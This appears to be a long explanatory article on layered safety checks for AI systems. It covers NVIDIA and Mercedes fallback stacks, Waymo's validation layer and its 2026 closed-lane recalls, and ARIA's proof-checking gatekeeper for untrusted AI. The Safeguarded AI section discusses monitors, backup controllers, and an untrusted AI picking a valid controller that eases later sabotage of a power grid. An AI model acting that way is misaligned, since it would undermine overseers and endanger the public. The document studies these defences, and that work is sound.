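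Public accounts differ on how the car chooses between the two stacks. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief (2025) shows sensor data entering both stacks. It also shows safety guardrails, a signal for anomalies and uncertainty, and either a "validated" plan from the learned model or a fallback plan going to the controls. Huang said that when confidence is low, a component called the policy and safety evaluator returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*). Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's driving software, said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path and that this is usually the AI's (RoboHorizon, *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed*, 2026).

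These descriptions may all be simplified versions of one mechanism, but taken literally, they describe different protections. A switch based on the learned model's confidence gives no protection when the model is confident and wrong. If the car ranks paths by safety and comfort together, it could choose a smooth path over a slightly safer one, unless it first rejects every path that breaks a fixed limit. Checking each plan against such limits would work however confident the model was.

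None of these accounts gives the limits, the evaluator's thresholds, how far ahead it checks, or how often it rejects a plan. They also don't explain how the evaluator ensures that it switches early enough for the fallback to prevent a collision, which the handover rule that Miller and colleagues analysed failed to ensure.

NVIDIA trusts the classical stack as a fallback, although it has also argued that building driving software from separate modules can introduce inefficiencies and errors. A fallback's job is easier than driving smoothly through a city, because it only has to recognise a dangerous plan and replace it with a safe one, such as stopping.

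### What outsiders have tested

The strongest independent evidence about the CLA comes from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, which named it the best performer of 2025. NVIDIA reports that the programme tested 49 models that year and says its own software contributed to the result. The rating covers crash protection, automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, and is good evidence that these work in Euro NCAP's tests. The rating does not measure how often the learned stack proposes a dangerous path through a city, or how many of those proposals the evaluator misses.

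NVIDIA also lists assessments by two German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The assessments cover its cybersecurity process, its operating system and DRIVE AV's compliance with UN requirements for complex electronic systems. The operating system conforms to the strictest integrity level in ISO 26262. TechDefused's *Nvidia at CES* reports NVIDIA's much broader claim that every line of code, chip and system in the car is safety-certified.

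Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything operates as designed. A certified operating system reduces the risk that the evaluator crashes or runs late, but it doesn't establish whether the evaluator's rules are good enough.

Journalists have ridden in the car in San Francisco, and Quartz reported that it handled the streets "with zero drama". Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius said he had driven through heavy traffic for more than an hour without having to intervene. Even a thousand hours without an intervention would only support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 330 hours.

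In the CLA, the driver can still catch errors that both stacks miss. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes the same two-stack design in the new S-Class, as part of a Level 4 system meant to support robotaxis. Level 4 cars drive without a supervising human within their operating domain, so only the other components can catch the learned stack's errors.

### The arithmetic of two layers

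NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs the Alpamayo model with "independent safety checks". A simple calculation shows how much the value of these checks depends on their independence.

Suppose a learned planner produces one hazardous plan per 10,000 hours, and a checker misses one hazardous plan in 1,000. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the planner's errors, a hazardous plan reaches the wheels at a rate of

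1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that a tenth of the hazardous plans have a cause that also blinds the checker. For example, low sun might hide a lorry from both. The checker misses all of these plans and still misses one in 1,000 of the others, so the rate is

1/10,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This is once in about 99,000 hours, a hundred times as often. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would follow a hazardous plan about ten times a day in total instead of once every ten days.

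| Share of hazards that also blind the checker | Checker's miss rate on the others | Hazardous plans followed, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows show that making the checker a thousand times better at ordinary hazards hardly lowers the rate. Reducing the share of common causes from 10% to 1% lowers it by a factor of nine.

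Ordinary tests can overlook this share. Engineers might feed a checker 10,000 faulty plans in clear weather, find that it misses ten, and correctly report a miss rate of one in 1,000, but they would not know how often it misses faulty plans in glare. Measuring the checker on the hazards that the planner produces in driving would take far longer. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the checker would have to catch about 3,000 hazards in a row. If the planner produces one every 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving.

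The CLA's two stacks could fail together for several reasons. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single NVIDIA chip and that the car has no lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances directly, but NVIDIA says the car's architecture includes diverse sensors and redundant hardware. Even with two chips, both stacks could miss the same object if they relied on the same camera. Both could also rely on the same wrong assumption, such as that the lorry ahead will never brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

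### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence between separately written programs dates from the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

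Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

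The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times, or about once in 1,000 cases. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about 0.3 times. But version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed, so despite its low failure rate, it would have been useless as a backup for version 8.

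Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in more than one version. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The specification was clear, and nobody had copied anyone else. The students made the same mistake because the second case is easy to overlook.

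The experiment was limited to a single problem and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that several versions are useless.

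A driving checker may also do better than a second version of the same program because it solves a different problem. The planner has to find a good path, while the checker only has to decide whether a given path is dangerous, so the checker need not repeat the planner's mistakes in choosing a path. This argument is weaker for perception, where both systems have to detect the same pedestrian, and weaker still if engineers train both on the same labelled images.

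Testing cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Engineers can still look for common causes of failure and remove them. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers study how components could fail together and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make their designs different. In a car, this could mean giving the checker a radar that low sun does not affect, running it on a separate computer, and testing it with recordings in which the planner failed.

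Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. The lower cost makes N-version programming attractive again, but if the same model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes than the programs written by 27 students at two universities.

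## Waymo's validation layer and the closed freeway lanes of 2026

Waymo's robotaxis also run a separate check on the paths a learned planner proposes, but they have no driver to catch what the check misses. In 2026 these cars drove into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events, and its recall filing on the spring events mentions none. The filings give an unusually detailed public record of how a layered driving system can fail.

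### From sensors to a checked path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes four steps:

1. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their attributes. It also produces embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from the camera images.
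3. A decoder takes both results, predicts what other road users will do, maps the surroundings and generates paths for the car. It also outputs "signals for trajectory validation".
4. A separate validation layer in the car verifies the paths.

The encoder, the vision-language model and the decoder make up Waymo's Foundation Model. The cars run smaller networks trained to imitate it.

During training, an error in the final path can adjust every part of Waymo's model, as in Tesla's end-to-end network. Unlike Tesla's network, Waymo's model must also produce objects, lane layouts and other quantities that people can name. Waymo says these structured outputs make it possible to check correctness and safety while the car is driving. They supply the distances and speeds that a checker needs.

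Waymo uses the vision-language model because distances and speeds are not always enough to decide how to drive. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the model can still prompt the car to take another route or turn round. The model is too slow to control the car directly, so it provides hints to the faster components.

### The argument against a single network

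In August 2026, Waymo objected to pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw pixels into steering commands, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company argues that it is hard to understand how such a network reaches a decision or to foresee its failures. Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot retry after an error the way a user can refresh a web page. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its operating scale.

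Waymo has not published the tests behind that finding in either post. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. The argument about opacity applies partly to Waymo too, since its planner is a large generative model, but a separate check can stop a bad path even if no one understands why the model generated it.

One objection to conventional stacks is that the planner loses whatever the list of objects leaves out. Waymo's design answers this by also giving its planner the embeddings, which can carry details no engineer thought to name. But a checker that works only from the structured outputs would not have those details.

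### What an "AI-based" backstop can guarantee

The August post describes the validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

"Hard" could mean that the planner cannot override the layer when it rejects a path. That can be true whether the layer is a trained network or a formula. But it does not guarantee any limit on how often the layer accepts a path it should reject.

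A stronger guarantee is possible if fixed rules make the decision and the trained parts only supply the inputs. For example, a rule could reject any path that needs more grip than the tyres can provide. Engineers could then prove that every accepted path satisfies the rule, provided that the estimates of speed, curvature and grip are right. A barrier filter's guarantee also depends on correct estimates.

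If a trained network instead judges whether a path is lawful or safe, there is no proof that its judgments are correct unless someone verifies the network. Without that, its developers can only measure how often it misses a bad path and state a statistical bound on that rate. Waymo's wording fits either design, or a mixture that uses formulas for the physics and a network to judge whether the path is lawful. Neither post lists the limits, gives a miss rate or explains what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

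### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in 2025. An NHTSA investigation opened in May 2024 had already found problems when Waymo's cars entered construction zones, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

Waymo's account of the spring events is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The dates and counts for the autumn events, which led to recall 26E086, come from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

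| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
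| 16–29 June | – | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | On 6 November Waymo narrowed the operating domain to reduce the cars' exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more entries, through areas marked off with cones | California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November |

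At least 15 of these 24 events happened on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. Fleets that share software tend to fail in clusters like this. None of the autumn events would appear in Waymo's crash statistics, because they involved no contact with the cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, cited two incidents in its order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

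A DMV spokesman called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to KPBS (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May events (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

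Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It was still working on the remedy when it filed the new recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reported on 30 November that a final fix was still pending.

### A path that passes every geometric check

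A car can enter a closed lane without breaking a limit on distance or motion. Suppose cones stand 40 metres apart along the edge of the lane, and a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide approaches at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour). After passing one cone, the car travels 35 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before it reaches the next. If it moves sideways at 2 metres per second, it can cross the line in 1 second and clear the cones behind and ahead by about 5 metres each.

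Suppose also that the nearest construction vehicle in the lane is 150 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 91 metres to stop. A checker that tests clearance, sideways acceleration and stopping distance would approve the path. It might even rank the path above staying behind a slow lorry in the open lane.

A traffic law such as "if a lane is closed, do not enter it" would forbid the path. But if the software has recorded the lane as open, the law's condition is false and every path satisfies it. A check with no bugs can therefore approve the car's entry into the work zone.

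The danger is also greater than the geometry alone suggests, because workers in a closed lane do not expect traffic and may stand with their backs to approaching cars, whereas a planner can reasonably assume that nobody will walk across an open freeway lane. If someone stepped out from behind a parked truck 40 metres ahead, the car in the example would hit them at almost 14 metres per second, even if it braked at 8 metres per second squared after its half-second response.

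The traffic break on Interstate 280 has the same structure. Officers drive slowly in front of traffic to keep the road ahead empty, so a car overtaking them would find an empty road. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but often cannot understand context (WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026)).

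### Two causes and a possible shared blind spot

In the June filing, Waymo attributed the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the work zone, or both. The filing does not list which of the seven cars each cause affected.

A car that failed to recognise the work zone had a perception failure, but the validation layer should still have rejected the path if it had its own correct information about the closure and a firm rule against entering. The layer may instead have relied on the model that proposed the path for the state of the lane. Waymo's December post makes this plausible, since the decoder produces both the paths and the signals for validating them. This is still an inference, because Waymo has not said which inputs the layer used on those days, and the filing doesn't mention the layer.

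The layer could also have its own perception and have misread the cones independently, or it could have no rule about temporary closures. Waymo describes the layer as "independent", but that may mean only that it is separate software. Unless the layer learns about the closure from another source, it adds little protection against this particular error, as the arithmetic of common causes for the Mercedes-Benz CLA suggests.

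If a car recognised the work zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard, the problem lay in the specification or in how the planner applied it. This case reveals more about the validation layer, because a layer that had information about the closure and an absolute rule against entering would have rejected the path. The layer therefore either lacked that information, had a rule that allowed exceptions, or had no such rule.

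A car sometimes has good reason to enter a closed lane. The lane may be the only escape from a skidding lorry, or a police officer may direct traffic into it. An absolute ban would cause harm in these cases. But if the rule allows exceptions, the checker has to compare risks, and it can make the same mistake as the planner. Physical limits have no such exceptions, so they are much better suited to a hard check than traffic laws are.

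The remedy for the spring events addressed both causes. The new software was better at recognising freeway work zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. When the car detected that it might be in a work zone, the software also slowed it and improved its response to emergency vehicles. These last two measures depend on that detection, so they are weak protection against a failure to recognise a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned work zones and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

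The autumn events show that these measures were not enough. The software may still have improved, but outsiders cannot tell because they don't know how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly or how many bad paths the validation layer rejected.

### Where the other recalls point

The closed lanes were not the first case in which a Waymo car detected something important and then responded badly to it. The categories in the third column below are an interpretation of the evidence, and Waymo does not use them.

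| Recall | What the car did | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early | Specification: avoiding an obstruction outranked waiting |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued | Specification or planning: slowing was not a sufficient response |
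| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Perception in some cases, priorities in others |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | Followed an officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer | Perception was interrupted, and the response to the interruption may also have been wrong |

The school-bus recall is the clearest failure of specification. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the way, the car could drive on to clear the road. Waymo had used this feature before without the problem. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it then began to wrongly classify waiting cars as blocking the bus.

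A fault in one component had therefore exposed an error in the order of two rules. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It stressed that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. That ability does protect people, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out too late for anyone to stop.

Waymo's fix made its cars prioritize waiting for the bus over moving out of the way, and all affected cars had it by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after the update. As with the freeway recall, Waymo had a specific explanation and a validated software change, but violations continued.

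In the flood case, an empty car encountered deep water on 20 April 2026 on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The road was in San Antonio, according to Geo News (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car had detected the water and "proceeded at reduced speed". A better detector alone would not have prevented this. The car needed a rule or planner that would stop it when the water's depth was uncertain.

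The recall over officers' signals did follow a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

An earlier recall concerned failures that geometric checks should catch. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). NHTSA said that several incidents it was investigating involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid. In the later cases, the vehicles mostly lacked semantic information: whose instructions apply, whether a lane is open, and when to wait although the road is clear.

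### Narrowing the operating domain

Waymo first responded to the flood by limiting where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency required an amended report describing that remedy.

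Restricting the domain works before anyone has found or fixed the cause. New software needs a diagnosis, retraining or new rules, and tests to show that it does not introduce another fault, while a fleet operator can close a road to its cars within hours. The restriction is also easy to justify, because a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however poor its planner is.

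This argument depends on an accurate map of the freeways and on routing software that obeys the restriction. Both are much easier to check than whether a network interprets cones correctly, because a road's freeway status rarely changes suddenly and anyone can compare the cars' routes with the map.

Unlike a ban on all freeway driving, a partial restriction that only keeps cars away from closures requires Waymo to know where and when each closure will occur. Road authorities announce planned work, but crews can start early, move cones or close a lane after a crash. This may be why three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the restriction. Infobae reports the timing but not the cause.

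The full ban does not fix the underlying fault, and Waymo's cars still encounter roadworks on ordinary streets. With the response time and braking used above, a car needs about 120 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour and about 21 metres from 25. A car that recognises a closure late on a city street is therefore much more likely to stop before it reaches anyone.

The restriction also costs Waymo money. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, told the New York Times that airport trips are a large part of the value the company could gain, and that they depend on freeways. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a partial restriction, even though it needs more assumptions.

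Waymo says the validation layer is in its cars and checks every path. But when the cars kept entering work zones, neither Waymo nor the DMV considered the layer enough reason to keep them on freeways. People reviewed the incidents and withdrew permission to drive there. The remaining assurance came from restricting which roads the learned policy could use.

The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The agency has not set an end date. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can take over if the planner and the validation layer both miss a closure.

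## The Safeguarded AI programme and its proof-checking gatekeeper

California's regulator banned Waymo's cars from freeways only after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Some researchers want to reverse that order for powerful AI, allowing a system to control something dangerous only after its developer has produced a guarantee covering the whole system and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this proposal. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to put it into practice, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

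### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, both relative to the world model.

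The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks covered only a network's inputs and outputs. The main addition in Safeguarded AI is a world model. With a model of how both aircraft move, an engineer can try to prove that they stay apart.

A world model can use probabilities where people know them and a set of possibilities where they don't. For example, it might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to running speed, without assigning a probability to any direction. The verifier must then prove safety for all of those movements.

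Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Weak end | Middle | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models that people can test; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws; 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
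| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which trained networks define some terms; 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no measured guarantee; 1–3: tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would eventually cover every input; 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered | 9: a proof, or a proven upper limit on the failure probability; 10: the same, short enough for people to read |

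They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. But a high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 proof that uses a black-box simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

### From a proposed controller to a running one

The gatekeeper is the arrangement that stands between a capable AI and the machine it is meant to control. In outline, it works as follows:

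1. People write the world model and the specification, possibly with help from AI, and audit both.
2. A capable AI searches for a controller and a proof certificate, a record of the proof detailed enough for a program to check mechanically. Nobody has to trust this AI.
3. A small, trusted checker tests the certificate against the world model and the specification. If any step fails, the operator does not use the controller.
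4. If the certificate passes, the controller runs, perhaps for a limited time. It then needs a new certificate, or the system moves to a safe mode.
5. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over.

The final step resembles the runtime switching in Auto GCAS, except that the backup also takes over when the model turns out to be wrong.

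An untrusted AI might still cause harm through its choice among valid solutions. If a thousand controllers meet the specification, it could pick one that makes the grid easier to sabotage later. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal and now directs ARIA's programme, discusses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only valid one, so that the AI could only provide it or withhold it. Where such a proof is too difficult, she would limit how many solutions the AI can choose from.

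### A battery that steadies a grid

Electricity supply and demand must match from moment to moment. Keeping them balanced in Britain cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024). Even a small improvement would therefore be valuable, but a mistake could cause a blackout.

Suppose a grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the specification requires its frequency to stay between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz. In the world model, a surplus of 100 megawatts (MW) raises the frequency by 0.01 Hz each second, and a shortage lowers it by the same amount. Unexpected changes in supply and demand cause a surplus or shortage of at most 300 MW. A battery can supply or absorb up to 400 MW, and a neural network sets its output once a second.

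The AI proposes a network and a certificate that divides the permitted frequencies into three ranges. For each range, the certificate gives limits on the network's command and a proof that the command stays within them. The checker then calculates the lowest and highest frequencies possible one second later.

| Frequency now | Certified battery command | Possible frequency one second later |
|---|---|---|
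| 49.80 to 49.92 Hz | Supply 350 to 400 MW | 49.805 to 49.99 Hz |
| 49.92 to 50.08 Hz | Anything the battery can do | 49.85 to 50.15 Hz |
| 50.08 to 50.20 Hz | Absorb 350 to 400 MW | 50.01 to 50.195 Hz |

In the first row, the lowest result comes from starting at 49.80 Hz with a shortage of 300 MW while the battery supplies 350 MW. The 50 MW surplus raises the frequency by 0.005 Hz. Every result in the table lies within the permitted range, so the range is an invariant set. The network will keep the frequency there indefinitely if the world model is right.

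Now suppose a power station fails and the grid loses 1,000 MW while the frequency is 50 Hz and the battery is idle. After one second the frequency is 49.90 Hz. The world model allowed a fall of only 0.03 Hz, so the monitor calls the backup, which starts reserve generators and disconnects factories that have agreed to this. Until the backup takes effect, the battery supplies 400 MW and the frequency keeps falling, but now by 0.06 Hz a second. It reaches 49.8 Hz about 1.7 seconds after the call, so a backup that needs two seconds is too slow.

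The original proof does not cover this emergency, which contradicts the proof's world model. The backup therefore needs its own guarantee, based on a model that includes the loss of a power station. Its specification could also be less demanding. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup has fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If the grid's backup only had to keep the frequency above 49.5 Hz, it would have almost seven seconds to act.

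### Finding a proof and checking it

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,633 into 89 × 97 by trying each prime number in turn takes 24 divisions, while checking those factors takes one multiplication.

The grid certificate is likewise easier to check than to find. The AI may have to train many networks and try many ways of dividing the frequencies before it finds a proof that works, but the checker only has to confirm the steps. It rejects a certificate with a false step even if the AI made the false step deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so nobody has to understand the controller or read the proof.

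A certificate must still exist, and some AI must find it. The battery's network has only one input, but current tools cannot verify large driving models. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann acknowledges that a conventional proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be achievable. She proposes instead training a second network as a certificate, like the stability certificates for the simulated quadrotor. Finding the certificate could use large amounts of AI labour while the checker stayed small.

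People must still trust the checker, the computer that runs it, the sensors, the specification and the world model. The world model is the hardest of these to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a case in which it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A controller that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model will then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

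(1 − ε)^*n*.

With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this guarantees safety with a probability of about 92% over a day and almost zero over a year. Guaranteeing 99.9% over a year would require an ε of about three in 100 billion. Supporting that figure by observation alone, at 95% confidence, would require engineers to watch the grid for about 3,000 years without finding an error in the model. The formula treats every model error as a possible failure, so a good backup could improve the result considerably. But even with a perfect proof, engineers would still have to estimate the probability of very rare events.

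### Objections about people, biology and measurement

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), where he argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

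Dickson doubts that anyone can soon model the threats that matter most. One proposed use is a machine that makes DNA but provably won't make dangerous sequences. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating an entire body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

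A model also needs measurements of its starting conditions. Dickson points to a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people must learn from observation.

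Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a model that is correct, but the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can use what she calls a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything that could really happen and perhaps much that could not. The grid model, for example, only needs a correct limit on the total surplus or shortage, so engineers don't have to measure individual kettles or predict when each household will switch one on.

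This is a good answer for the grid, where many small demands average out, but wider limits can make certification impossible. If the engineers doubted the 300 MW limit and raised it to 500 MW, they could not certify any controller for the 400 MW battery, because a long shortage of 500 MW would eventually take the frequency below 49.8 Hz whatever the controller did. They would have to buy more capacity or justify the 300 MW limit.

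For DNA, Ammann proposes checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. This avoids simulating the whole body, though it would reject some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only one way to cause harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

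Human behaviour is harder to bound than the behaviour of a simple physical device. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allowed any reaction to a message would be sound, but almost every message would then count as unsafe. Ammann accepts much of this objection. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

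Driving falls between these cases. Cars obey well-known physics, but other drivers and pedestrians make choices. As the developers of RSS recognised, a model that allowed every driver to swerve at any moment would rule out driving altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether assumptions about the operating domain still hold. However, a monitor that cannot detect a closed lane will miss it when the model wrongly assumes the lane is open.

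Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to protect against it. This doesn't follow, because an attacker with a rough model can try repeatedly and correct its mistakes, while a guarantee has to hold every time. The attacker's model may also be a network that nobody can audit.

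### Harms missing from the specification

A controller can satisfy its specification and still do serious harm. If the grid's controller could also disconnect customers, it might keep the frequency within limits by cutting power to a hospital. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built a system correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. A proof certificate provides only verification.

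Engineers could add a rule to protect hospitals, but they would have to think of it first. Dickson's harder example is misinformation, where a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Nobody has a precise definition that covers such cases.

Ammann replies that the specification does not need to describe everything people value. It can name states that a system must avoid, and because it is explicit, outsiders can read it and object. AI systems could also search for surprising cases that it permits. In the grid example, such a search might reveal that the specification allows the controller to disconnect a hospital, before the controller does so. This helps when a reviewer can recognise the harm after seeing it, but less if the world model leaves out relevant facts, such as which customers are hospitals.

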